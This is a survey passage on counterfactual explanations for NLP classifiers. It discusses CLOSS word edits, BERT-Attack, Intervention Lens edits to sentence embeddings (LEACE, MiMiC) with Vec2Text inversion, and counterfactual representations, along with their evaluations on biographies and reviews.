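One review called an episode of the detective series Columbo "one of the best". Changing "best" to "worse" made RoBERTa label the review negative, even though the review still described the plot as "ingenious" and the supporting actors as "excellent". Pope and Fern conclude from such cases that the classifier may respond to a few sentiment words and ignore most of the text.

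The results for BERT-Attack support them. With its restrictions in place, it replaced 4.4 per cent of the words in IMDB reviews and reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9 to 11.4 per cent. Li, Ma and colleagues likewise concluded that the classifier judges long reviews by only a few words. Their evidence is stronger in one respect, because BERT-Attack's replacements were meant to preserve the meaning, whereas "worse" contradicts "best".

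The Columbo example is harder to interpret because the edited review contradicts itself. A classifier could reasonably give an overall verdict on an episode more weight than a remark about its plot. And because CLOSS stops as soon as the label changes, the classifier may have been almost undecided about the new version.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls a text a counterfactual only if its correct label changes too, and adversarial if it does not. By that definition, anyone who still considers the edited review positive would call it adversarial. Pope and Fern do not require the correct label to change, and the page for Pope's code, *CLOSS*, describes the method as an "adversarial attack".

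QNLI provides a clearer example of a fault. One question asked who the ESPN Deportes "commentators" for Super Bowl 50 were, and the passage did not name them. CLOSS replaced "commentators" with "agreements", a form of a word in the passage, and the classifier then labeled the question as answered. The edit is implausible, and no passage could answer the resulting question, but the new label suggests that the classifier relies on words that the question and passage share. Another edit changed "Luther's last sermon" to "Luther's new sermon", and the label changed from answered to unanswered. This is weaker evidence, because the passage describes only his last sermon and a careful reader might agree with the new label.

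A single flip cannot show that a classifier generally follows such a rule. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a more direct test. In its example, a pair of sentences contains opposing absolute words, a pattern that strongly predicts the label "contradiction". An automated system rewrites the pair to remove the pattern while keeping the contradiction. If the classifier changes its label, it was relying on the pattern. CLOSS could suggest which rules to test this way.

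Non-words are harder to learn from. In one glowing review, CLOSS changed "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie", and BERT's label became negative even though the review still contained "fantastic" twice. In another, CLOSS changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series" and made two other changes. These non-words probably come from word fragments in the vocabulary, as with CounterfactualGAN's garbled words. If CLOSS replaced "under" with a fragment such as "ec", the fragment would attach to both "this" and "rated". Pope and Fern suggest that CLOSS may use non-words to remove the influence of a phrase that it cannot delete.

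Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that a small, visible change is not enough for an explanation if it means nothing to people. Their example is an attack that changes one pixel of an image, which people can see but can't learn a reason from. "Thisecrated" is likewise a visible change that gives readers no reason. Freiesleben also points out that a search for the closest input with another label can easily end at an input unlike the training data, where the classifier is unreliable.

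The flip to negative could mean that "underrated" was essential to the positive label, or only that BERT responds unpredictably to strange tokens. Replacing "underrated" with a neutral word such as "new" would help distinguish these possibilities. If the review stayed positive, the non-word would be the more likely cause of the flip.

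## Intervention Lens: turning edited sentence embeddings back into text

Intervention Lens compresses a whole text into a single vector, edits the vector, and writes a new text from the edited vector alone, whereas CLOSS copies most of the original text and replaces a few words. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues introduced the method in *Intervention Lens* (2024), which they renamed *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* when they revised it in 2025.

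The vector is a sentence embedding, the kind that search engines use to find texts with similar meanings. Avitan and colleagues took theirs from GTR-base, an encoder built for search, which has no decoder. They therefore trained a separate network, the inversion model, to turn its vectors back into text. The whole method is

x′ = D( f( E(x) ) )

where E is the encoder, f is the edit and D is the inversion model.

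The edit changes a concept for which labelled examples exist, such as the gender of the person in a biography, rather than targeting a particular classifier's label. To explain a classifier, a user would run it on the original and new biographies and compare the labels.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

One of the edits, LEACE, removes a concept from the vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, began with linear classifiers, which score a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates. The average score of a group of vectors therefore equals the score of the group's mean vector. If men's and women's biographies have the same mean vector, every linear classifier gives the two groups the same average score. Belrose and colleagues proved that equal means are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than one that always gives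 the same answer.

LEACE makes the means equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two classes, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Of all the linear edits that make the means equal, this one changes the vectors least, by average squared distance.

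Suppose one coordinate averages 2 for men and 4 for women, the groups are equally large, and no other coordinate correlates with gender or with this one. LEACE then sets the coordinate to 3 for everybody. A nonlinear classifier may still recover gender from other differences, for example if the women's vectors are more spread out in some direction.

### Moving a vector to the other class with MiMiC

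Erasure is often the wrong way to change what a model writes. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text and so may go on producing both. The paper instead derives two edits that move vectors from a source class to a target class.

If only the means have to match, the smallest edit adds the difference between the two class means to every vector. Shen and colleagues' "sentiment vector" worked the same way. Singh and colleagues' other edit, MiMiC (short for "minimally modified counterfactuals"), also matches the variances. In one dimension, it is

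x′ = μₜ + (σₜ / σₛ) · (x − μₛ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, s is the source class and t is the target class. If men average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and women average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a man's value of 3 becomes 4.5. It was one standard deviation above the men's average and is now one standard deviation above the women's.

With many dimensions, MiMiC has to match the covariance matrices Σₛ and Σₜ, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

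x′ = μₜ + A (x − μₛ), with A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

If both classes follow Gaussian distributions, the vectors MiMiC edits have exactly the same distribution as the target class. But real embeddings need not be Gaussian, so MiMiC may move some vectors to regions that contain no embeddings of real text.

Avitan and colleagues added a stronger edit, MiMiC+, which applies MiMiC and then moves the vector further along the line between the class means, by twice the distance between them. In the example above, the edited men would average 8, beyond the women's average of 4. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would move the vectors back past the men's average. This is probably a mistake, because the edited texts contain more markers of the target gender than MiMiC's do.

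### Guessing a text and correcting it

The inversion model comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, who wanted to show that a stolen database of embeddings can expose private documents. Their program, Vec2Text, looks for the text x̂ whose embedding points in the most similar direction to a given vector e:

x̂ = the text that maximises cos( E(x̂), e )

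It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a first guess from the vector e.
2. The encoder turns the guess into a vector ê.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of rounds or the vectors are close enough.

Vec2Text needs only the encoder's output, whereas PPLM needs a gradient. In one example, the original text is about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. Vec2Text's first guess was "Nabo Gass (11 August 1974 in Erlangen, Germany) is an artist", with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The second guess had the right year and occupation but the wrong day and town. The third was missing one comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

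Most of Vec2Text's accuracy comes from repeatedly correcting its first guess. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept at each round, Vec2Text recovered 92 per cent of the passages word for word. In a separate test without the extra candidates, it recovered 52 per cent after 50 rounds when the corrector received the guess's vector, but only 4 per cent when it did not.

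Exact recovery is much less common for longer texts. With an OpenAI encoder, it fell from 61 per cent for texts of about 32 tokens to 8 per cent for texts of about 81. Avitan and colleagues trained their own version on passages of 64 tokens and adapted it to biographies, whose median length is 72 tokens.

### Inverting a vector that no text produced

When Vec2Text recovers the text that an unedited embedding came from, the similarity reaches 1. An edited vector may not be the embedding of any text, in which case the corrector can approach it but never match it exactly. The corrector may also have to work from inputs unlike any it saw in training, much like a decoder given a point in a latent hole.

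Morris and colleagues tested random noise as a defence against theft, and their results give an idea of how sensitive the inversion is. They added noise to the embeddings of 32-token texts and ran ten rounds of correction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original text, from 80 to 72. At 0.01, BLEU fell to 10 and Vec2Text could no longer recover the wording, although search results based on the same vectors hardly got worse.

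A MiMiC edit moves vectors consistently towards a region that real biographies occupy, so it may do less harm than random noise of the same size. But the experiment shows that an inversion model can be nearly perfect on unedited vectors and still fail on vectors a short distance away.

### Gender edits on biographies

Avitan and colleagues used the Bias in Bios dataset, a large collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Five native English speakers compared originals with edited versions, making 100 judgements for each kind of edit in each direction. They decided whether each text described a man or a woman, and which of the two was more readable.

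| Edit | Original gender | Edited text read as male (%) | Edited text read as female (%) | Original more readable (%) | Edited text more readable (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiMiC | Female | 82 | 17 | 71 | 21 |
| MiMiC | Male | 9 | 86 | 41 | 44 |
| MiMiC+ | Female | 84 | 16 | 76 | 14 |
| MiMiC+ | Male | 9 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| LEACE | Female | 66 | 26 | 55 | 16 |
| LEACE | Male | 64 | 32 | 52 | 28 |

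MiMiC clearly changes the gender that readers perceive. The extra push in MiMiC+ adds only two percentage points in each direction.

With LEACE, readers saw a man in about two thirds of the texts, whatever the original gender. This would be expected if LEACE had removed the gender information and the inversion model had to guess. English biographies nearly always use "he" or "she", so the model still has to produce a gendered text even if the vector doesn't encode a gender. The gender was unclear in only 4 to 8 per cent of the texts. Men appear more often than in the data, where they make up 52 per cent of the biographies that fit within 64 tokens.

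Avitan and colleagues found a significant loss of readability only when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changed the gender from female to male. They do not explain why the two directions differed. They tested whether judges preferred the original more than half the time, and counted every "same" answer as not preferring it. Without these ties, judges preferred the original to the LEACE version in 55 of 71 cases for women and 52 of 80 for men. Both results would be significant if the judgements were independent.

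The judges also preferred the original text more often than the edited text on grammar in all six rows of the table, although Avitan and colleagues report no loss. About half the answers were ties, but the original won by 37 to 6 when MiMiC turned women into men. The judges often disagreed about readability and grammar, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more about gender, with a kappa of 0.6.

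### Lower perplexity than the originals

The automatic scores show no loss of fluency. Avitan and colleagues measured perplexity with two language models and also scored reconstructions made by inverting the unedited vectors.

| Text | Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original biographies | 22.6 | 104.7 |
| Unedited reconstructions | 18.2 | 52.6 |
| LEACE | 18.8 | 53.4 |
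| MiMiC | 18.3 | 51.6 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.1 | 48.8 |

The large drop in perplexity comes from the inversion, and the edits make almost no difference. A real biography contains unusual names, dates and phrases that a language model cannot predict. When the vector does not fully specify these, the inversion model replaces them with likelier ones, and the perplexity falls. For a 64-token text, a fall from 22.6 to 18.2 makes the text about a million times as probable under the language model.

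Low perplexity can again hide lost content, and there is some independent evidence that it does here. A classifier trained on the original biographies identified people's professions correctly 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for one trained on the unedited reconstructions. Some of the gap may come from differences in style between the reconstructions and the test texts. But an imperfect inversion would also tend to blur details that identify a profession, such as an employer or a specialism.

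In the 2025 version of the paper, Avitan and colleagues warn that perplexity may not reflect shifts in meaning, and they recommend combining it with human judgements. Their human judges, however, rated readability, grammar and gender, but not whether the rest of the biography had stayed the same.

### The lawyer from Florida

According to one biography, Barry Wax provides legal representation in Florida "for a variety of different issues". He is admitted to practise before the state's courts, and the Super Lawyers directory selected him for 2017–2018.

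MiMiC turned him into "Ms. Wax" and changed the pronouns, as intended. But it also dated the selection to 2016, dropped the admission to the courts, and added a list of practice areas (labour and employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law). The wording became clumsy too, with Ms. Wax "selected by her peers to be selected by Florida Super Lawyers". MiMiC+ changed the text even more. Its "Ms. Barry" practises only family law, including "spousal care" and child custody, and the list mentions legal malpractice twice.

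If a classifier gave Ms. Wax a different label, the cause could be her gender, the family law or the missing court admission.

The LEACE version still describes a man, but it also drops the court admission and says that he represents clients in "a variety of practice areas". These changes therefore do not depend on turning him into a woman, and probably come from the inversion model using stock phrases from lawyers' biographies. But the focus on family law probably comes from the edit itself, because it grows with the edit's strength. Family law is absent from the LEACE version, appears last in MiMiC's list and is the whole practice under MiMiC+.

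### What the edit carries with it

A better comparison is between the edited text and an unedited reconstruction of the same biography, because both have passed through the inversion model. Avitan and colleagues print a random sample of such pairs. In one, the unedited reconstruction describes a Dr. Ahn, "board certified by the American Board of Pediatrics". After MiMiC, Dr. Ahn is a woman with a certificate from the American Academy of Nurse Practitioners. In another, MiMiC+ changes a man in Arkansas with an MD into a woman who is a registered nurse.

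MiMiC makes such changes because it matches the averages of the two classes in every direction, and women's and men's biographies differ on average in more than their pronouns. Suppose one coordinate measured how much a biography is about nursing, with an average of 0.1 for men and 0.3 for women. MiMiC would raise the men's average to 0.3, shifting the male doctors along with all the other men. The change from doctor to nurse would then come from the edit itself, so even a perfect inversion model would reproduce it.

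Avitan and colleagues looked for this pattern across about 14,600 biographies. For each word w, they compared how often it occurs in the edited texts and in the unedited reconstructions:

log [ p(w | edited) / p(w | unedited reconstruction) ]

When MiMiC changed the subject from a man to a woman, the words that rose most in frequency included "ms", "she's" and "jennifer", but also "domestic", "maternal" and "newborn", while "enterprise", "prof" and "hardware" fell. When it changed a woman to a man, "developer" and "managers" rose and "classrooms" fell. In doctors' biographies, "Ms" often replaced "Dr." when the subject became a woman.

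These lists show which associations with gender the encoder has stored, which was one aim of the method. The evidence for individual words is weak because a word that occurs only a few times can rank high. For example, identification numbers such as 1215242727 are among the words that rose most. The comparison also removes only the errors that the inversion model makes on unedited vectors, so any extra errors it makes on edited vectors still count as effects of the edit. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate inversion errors from the effects of the edit.

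The associations are a serious problem when explaining a classifier. Suppose a classifier labels Dr. Ahn's original biography "physician" and the edited one "nurse". A reader who knew only that the edit concerned gender might conclude that the classifier is biased, even though it labeled the new text correctly. A classifier that works on vectors could take the edited vector directly, which would avoid the inversion error, but the vector would still encode nursing.

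The edited biographies were more useful as training data. Avitan and colleagues measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy within each profession differs between men and women. Adding MiMiC's biographies to the originals reduced this gap from 14.3 to 12.1 points, and adding those from MiMiC+ reduced it to 10.6, with a loss of less than one point in overall accuracy. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies is much simpler and gave a gap of 11.2, which only MiMiC+ improved on.

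### A test with real counterfactuals

An experiment in *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) separates the effects of inversion and editing more cleanly. Saillenfest used simple rules to swap the gendered words in 628 biographies of fewer than 32 tokens, which gave a correct counterfactual for each text. He encoded these counterfactuals and inverted their vectors without any edit, which shows how well the inversion model does when the vector is exactly right. He then edited the original biographies' vectors in several ways, inverted them, and compared the results with the same correct counterfactuals.

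MUtE, Saillenfest's own editing method, transforms the vectors of each gender separately until both groups have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. To change a man's vector into a woman's, it applies the men's transformation and then the inverse of the women's. It can therefore account for finer differences between the groups than differences in mean and variance.

| Vector given to the inversion model | Overlap with the correct counterfactual (BLEU) | Gendered words that match the target (%) |
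|---|---:|---:|
| Embedding of the correct counterfactual | 78.7 | 98 |
| Original, moved by the difference in means | 61.0 | 46 |
| Original, edited with MiMiC | 60.5 | 65 |
| Original, edited with MUtE | 32.9 | 85 |
| Original, edited with a linear version of MUtE | 31.2 | 92 |

The inversion model does well in the top row. Given the vector of the correct counterfactual, it gets 98 per cent of the gendered words right and keeps most of the other words. Inversion lowers BLEU by about 21 points. MiMiC lowers it by another 18 because it doesn't move the original's vector to where the correct counterfactual's vector lies. Some of those 18 points come from pronouns that failed to change, and some from lost content.

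MiMiC matched the target gender in only 65 per cent of the gendered words here, although Avitan and colleagues' judges read 82 to 86 per cent of its texts as the target gender. The first figure scores each gendered word separately, while the judges had to choose one gender for the whole text. In one biography of a male mathematician, MiMiC produced "He received her BA", which counts as one failure and one success. Another difference is that Avitan and colleagues had adapted their inversion model to biographies.

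The correct counterfactuals in the top row of the table change nearly every gendered word and still reach a BLEU of 78.7, so a thorough change of gender doesn't require much rewriting. This counts against Saillenfest's argument that MiMiC's overlap is high largely because it changes too little, and that MUtE's is low because it edits more thoroughly.

MUtE's rewrite of the mathematician's biography is fluent and contains most of the right words, but it connects them incorrectly. In the original, he took his first degree at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and his PhD at the University of South Carolina. MUtE made every pronoun female, but it also moved Mercyhurst to South Carolina and changed the PhD institution to an "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

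### Newer inversion models

Research on inversion has continued, mostly because of the risk to privacy. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeats Morris and colleagues' work and examines noise as a defence.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) removes the need to train an inversion model for every encoder. A general language model proposes continuations word by word, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are most similar to the target. It then prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result so far, and finally runs a correction model. This design looks promising for edited vectors because the search can target any point in the embedding space. But the method prioritizes closeness to the target over fluency, and the paper defines the task for vectors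 that an encoder produced from a text.

None of these three studies was designed to decode a vector after its meaning had been changed. Their success at recovering the original text is therefore weak evidence about counterfactuals, as Morris and colleagues' experiment with noise suggests.

Even a perfect search could not always recover the right text. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that encoders pool the vectors of individual words into one, so different texts can have the same vector. Morris and colleagues found no sign that this is a problem for real texts. When two vectors were very similar, the wording of their texts nearly always was too. They did not test whether this holds near edited vectors.

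### SMOTExT and other decoders of mixed vectors

Some recent work does decode altered vectors, usually to create extra training data. *SMOTExT* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) takes a random point on the line between the embeddings of two texts from the same class.

The decoder is xRAG, a system that lets a language model take in a whole document as a single vector. A small trained layer converts the vector into the same form as a token embedding, and the language model then writes text as if paraphrasing a document with that embedding. The method doesn't iteratively correct this text, so it never checks whether the text's embedding is close to the mixed vector.

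In their example, one patient is a 24-year-old man with a mild sore throat. The other is a 78-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and an earlier heart attack, who is short of breath and has a dry cough. The decoded mixture describes a 72-year-old man with chest pain, shortness of breath, diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician found the case realistic, but the text is several times as long as either original. It omits the earlier heart attack and adds many details found in neither original, including high cholesterol, a smoking habit given up ten years earlier and a chest X-ray with a possible infiltrate.

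Plausible invented details may be harmless in training data, but they would mislead the reader of a counterfactual explanation. Bystroński and colleagues do not show xRAG's output for an unmixed vector, so it is unclear how many of the details come from the mixing and how many xRAG would have added anyway.

Bystroński and colleagues report only indirect measurements. A classifier trained on 1,000 real newsgroup posts was 83.6 per cent accurate. Adding 2,600 decoded mixtures raised this to 83.9 per cent, and training on the mixtures alone gave 80.4 per cent. The decoded texts therefore keep much of what identifies a topic, which is a far looser requirement than staying close to a particular text. The researchers acknowledge that a mixed vector may be off-distribution, especially if the two texts are very different.

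Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) mix two mathematics problems token by token in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*. They average the weighted embeddings of the two first tokens, then of the two second tokens, and so on, and prompt a language model to copy the result. Tokens in the same position are usually unrelated, so the copy is probably not a coherent problem. A larger model then receives the copy as a "partial example", along with both original problems, and has to turn it into a legitimate problem.

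After training on 500 of the finished problems, Mistral 7B solved 62 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 35 per cent after training on problems derived from random examples. But the method also chose its examples from sparsely covered regions of the embedding space and gave the larger model two originals instead of one. Jayaraman and colleagues did not test the decoded text separately, so it may have contributed little to the gain.

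### Edits inside a language model

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on a language model's hidden states. A network similar to an autoencoder learned to reconstruct these states using an internal code for the language of the text. Subtracting the French code and adding the Spanish one made the model write in Spanish. Given a French phrase about a place in Utah, the model wrote that El Chorro is a village on the Costa del Sol. The evaluation scored only whether the language was right, so this output counts as a success even though it describes a different place.

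The sparse-autoencoder steering mentioned with GYC also changes hidden states as a model generates text, so it need not recover a whole text from one edited vector. Meshchaninov and colleagues tested Cosmos, their autoencoder for latent diffusion, on points between two texts but not on edits that must preserve an original text.

| Method | Altered vectors tested | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
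| Intervention Lens | Gender edits | Perceived gender, readability, grammar, perplexity |
| MUtE | Gender edits | Overlap with a correct counterfactual, gendered words |
| SMOTExT | Mixtures of two texts | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the output |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Mixtures of two texts | Accuracy of a model trained on repaired output |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | Change of language | Language of the output |
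| Cosmos | Mixtures of two texts | Perplexity |

Only MUtE's test compares the decoded text with a known right answer.

### Keeping what the vector leaves out

Methods for images can protect details that the edit should not change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that edits a single vector for the whole image, as Intervention Lens does for a text. Before the edit, the image system also computes a second code from the original image to store what the vector does not determine, such as pose, layout and texture. A diffusion model then decodes the edited vector together with this code, producing a changed version of the same image instead of a new image with the desired attribute. However, the information is not guaranteed to split between the vector and the code in this way.

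Intervention Lens has no such code, so its inversion model must guess any details missing from the vector. Giving it the original biography as a second input would let it copy Barry Wax's dates and his admission to the Florida courts. CASPer similarly gives its decoder access to the input at every word. However, it would be hard to stop the model from copying "he" as well.

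## Counterfactual representations: explaining without decoding

Many of the unwanted changes in the edited biographies came from turning the vector back into text. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) skip this step in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. They give the edited vector, which they call a counterfactual representation, to the classifier and compare the new prediction with the original.

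The main argument for counterfactual representations is that some texts have no sensible counterfactual. Suppose a biography describes a woman who gave birth to twins while she was captain of the national women's football team. Changing only the pronouns produces an implausible text, and changing the birth and the team as well alters much more than gender. But one can still change the part of the text's vector representation that encodes gender, even if no sentence matches the result. Editing vectors also costs far less than having people or a language model rewrite texts.

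### Replacing one part of the vector

The method splits a text's vector into two parts:

x = x∥ + x⊥

x∥ is the part that reveals the attribute to a linear classifier, and x⊥ is the rest. If the attribute has two values, x∥ is the component along the line between the average vectors of the two groups. If it has three, x∥ is the component in the plane through the three averages. As with LEACE, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from what is left.

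The edit keeps x⊥ and replaces x∥. To find the replacement, Lemberger and Saillenfest take the training texts that have the target value z and fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥. The counterfactual representation is

x′ = x⊥ + W(z) · x⊥ + b(z)

where W(z) and b(z) are the regression's coefficients.

Suppose a vector has only two coordinates, g for gender and h for everything else, and among women g is typically 4 + 0.5h. A man with g = 1 and h = 2 gets a new g of 5 and keeps his h. Another man with g = 3 and h = 2 gets the same edited vector, because the regression ignores the old value of g. MiMiC would preserve the difference between the two men.

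Lemberger and Saillenfest call the edit minimally disruptive because it affects few dimensions. In a BERT vector of 768 numbers, changing gender moves the vector along one direction, and changing an attribute with three values moves it within a plane. However, this does not limit how far the vector moves. The direction may also encode more than gender, so the edit can change other content too, as when MiMiC turned doctors into nurses.

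### Pearl's definition of a counterfactual

In his causal theory, the computer scientist Judea Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. He first uses the observed facts to infer the chance factors in the case, called noise. He then sets one variable to a new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Lemberger and Saillenfest propose a causal model in which the attribute, x⊥ and noise together determine x∥, and the classifier's prediction depends on both parts of the vector. Each value of the attribute has its own independent noise, so a man's biography reveals his noise as a man but not what it would have been as a woman. His counterfactual is a range of possible vectors, and x′ is their average.

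If both genders shared one noise value, the counterfactual would be a single vector, and a man with an unusually high x∥ would keep that deviation as a woman. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this version because nothing about how people write texts justifies a fixed relation between the two vectors. But independent noise is also an assumption, and real texts cannot be used to test which version is right, because both predict the same distribution of texts. The edit is therefore a proper counterfactual in Pearl's sense if one accepts their causal model.

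### A test on synthetic texts

To compare edited vectors with real counterfactual texts, Lemberger and Saillenfest generated 40,000 short texts from templates. Each text describes a person in one of five moods, and first names and pronouns indicate gender and one of three racial groups. A program made the counterfactuals by replacing these words, so that "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" became "Hugh found him in an amazing situation".

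A logistic regression on BERT vectors predicted each text's mood. One version was trained on balanced data and another on biased data, in which 80 per cent of the joyful texts and 20 per cent of the others were about women. Half of the texts about women in the biased data were therefore joyful, compared with 6 per cent of those about men. A similar dataset was biased by race, and every classifier was tested on balanced texts.

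The table shows how often the classifier predicted the same mood for the edited vector as for the real counterfactual text. The other columns give the average distance between its two sets of probabilities for the five moods, where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means completely different ones.

| Attribute and training data | Same mood predicted (%) | Distance, edited vector to real counterfactual | Distance, original to real counterfactual | Distance, original to edited vector |
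|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender, balanced | 82.7 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, biased | 71.8 | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 82.9 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, biased | 73.9 | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest emphasise that when the training data is biased, the average effect of the edit (last column) is close to the average effect of rewriting the text (second-to-last column). This supports using the edits to estimate how strongly a biased classifier responds to an attribute on average.

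The results for individual texts are much weaker. On average, editing the vector did not bring the model's prediction any closer to its prediction for the real counterfactual, and in the two biased settings it moved the prediction slightly further away.

The real counterfactuals may account for part of the mismatch. The classifier trained on balanced data should have learned little association between mood and gender, yet rewriting the text changed its predictions by 0.159. BERT's vector probably depends on the particular name, so replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes more than gender. If so, the edit's effect of 0.013 may be the better estimate of the influence of gender alone. Replacing one woman's name with another's would show how much of the 0.159 comes from names.

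Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small number of badly matched texts spoil the results in the biased settings. They ranked the texts by how closely the prediction for the edited vector agreed with the prediction for the real counterfactual, then compared estimated and true effects among the best matches. For gender, the correlation was above 0.75 for the best-matched 66 per cent of texts and above 0.5 for the best-matched 91 per cent. But this ranking favours texts with accurate estimates, and it requires the real counterfactuals, which a user of the method would not have.

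### A test on restaurant reviews

The more realistic test used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which human editors had changed the opinion on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). A linear classifier on top of a fine-tuned BERT predicted each review's rating from one to five stars. Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their own edits with a simple matching method, which looks for another original review with the same opinions as the human-edited one.

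The table shows how much the predicted rating rose, in stars, when the opinion on one aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human-edited reviews | Edited vectors | Matched reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The edited vectors gave roughly the right order of importance but were off by an average of 0.42 stars, compared with 0.08 for matched reviews. They did better when the change removed an opinion, with an average error of 0.15 stars compared with 0.22.

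For individual reviews, Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the estimated and true shifts in the probabilities of the five ratings. The edited vectors had an average error of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for matched reviews and 0.93 for random guesses. The edited vectors were better at estimating the size of a shift than its direction. They scored 0.87 on a measure of direction alone, where 0 is perfect, which is slightly worse than matched reviews at 0.83 and not far from random guesses at 1.00.

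The matching method was also at a disadvantage because it relied on a program to identify the opinions in each review, and that program was right only 68 per cent of the time. Even so, the edited vectors are a reasonable baseline that needs little computation, and Lemberger and Saillenfest present them as such.

### A measured effect instead of an example

An edited vector is a list of 768 numbers, so a reader cannot learn anything by looking at it. The method shows how much a prediction depends on gender, but not which words revealed the gender or what a different text would have said. Someone contesting a decision could not check whether the comparison was fair, whereas anyone can see that Barry Wax's biography no longer mentions his court admission.

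One answer is to report patterns in the labels. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied the method to the Bias in Bios biographies and counted the errors that disappeared when they changed the gender. After the edit, the classifier correctly labelled some male interior designers, 38 per cent of whom it had previously labelled as architects. It also correctly labelled some female surgeons, 11 per cent of whom it had previously labelled as physicians.

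These findings are easy to understand without any counterfactual text. They include eight of the ten most affected pairs of occupations that an earlier study found by swapping gendered words. However, some of the groups may be small, since the rates reported for male interior designers would fit a group of only 39 men.

Another answer is to look up the real text nearest to the edited vector. Lemberger and Saillenfest tried this with single words, searching a vocabulary of 150,000 for the closest match. "Cowboys" became "cowgirls" and "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen", but "feminist" became "marxist" and "federer" became "sharapova", a different tennis player. The search excluded any word closer to the original vector than to the edited one, so it could not return the original word. For whole biographies, no complete list of possible texts exists, and the nearest real biography would be about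 somebody else.

### Choosing the attribute in advance

The method also requires users to choose which properties to test before they begin an experiment. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a general limitation of editing a model's internal vectors. Users also need labelled examples of each property.

CLOSS changed a classifier's answer by replacing "commentators" with "agreements", a substitution few people would think to test. Editing a representation for gender could not have revealed this. Counterfactual representations are therefore better suited to auditing a classifier for a known concern, such as discrimination, than to searching for unknown faults.

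### Edits that a probe and a model treat differently

Researchers often check whether an edit worked by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors. In the synthetic test, a probe for gender or race gave the edited vector the same label as the real counterfactual 91 to 95 per cent of the time. The mood classifier did so only 72 to 83 per cent of the time. An edit can thus pass this check more often than it reproduces the effect of the real text.

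Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, found a more extreme case. They trained probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's vectors, then changed the vectors by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different structure. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by the question "Who was desperate?" The answer is either both groups or only the men, depending on how one reads the sentence.

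Tucker and colleagues' edits changed the probe's output as intended but hardly changed the answers of a BERT model trained to answer questions. The layer at which they inserted the edited vectors mattered more than which reading the vectors encoded. The same technique worked on a BERT model that fills in missing words, making "were" or "was" more likely as the structure required. The researchers suggested that the question-answering model did not use grammatical structure.

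In a follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) reversed this conclusion. They found that either half of a BERT vector contained almost as much information about structure as the whole, so a probe could learn to read one copy of the information while the model used another. The researchers hid random parts of the vectors while training new probes, which forced the probes to use every copy. Edits based on these probes did change the model's answers.

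The earlier edits had probably produced vectors in which one copy encoded the new structure and another still encoded the old one. No real sentence would produce such a vector, but the probe could not detect the contradiction. Researchers may therefore wrongly take a failed edit as evidence that a classifier ignores an attribute.

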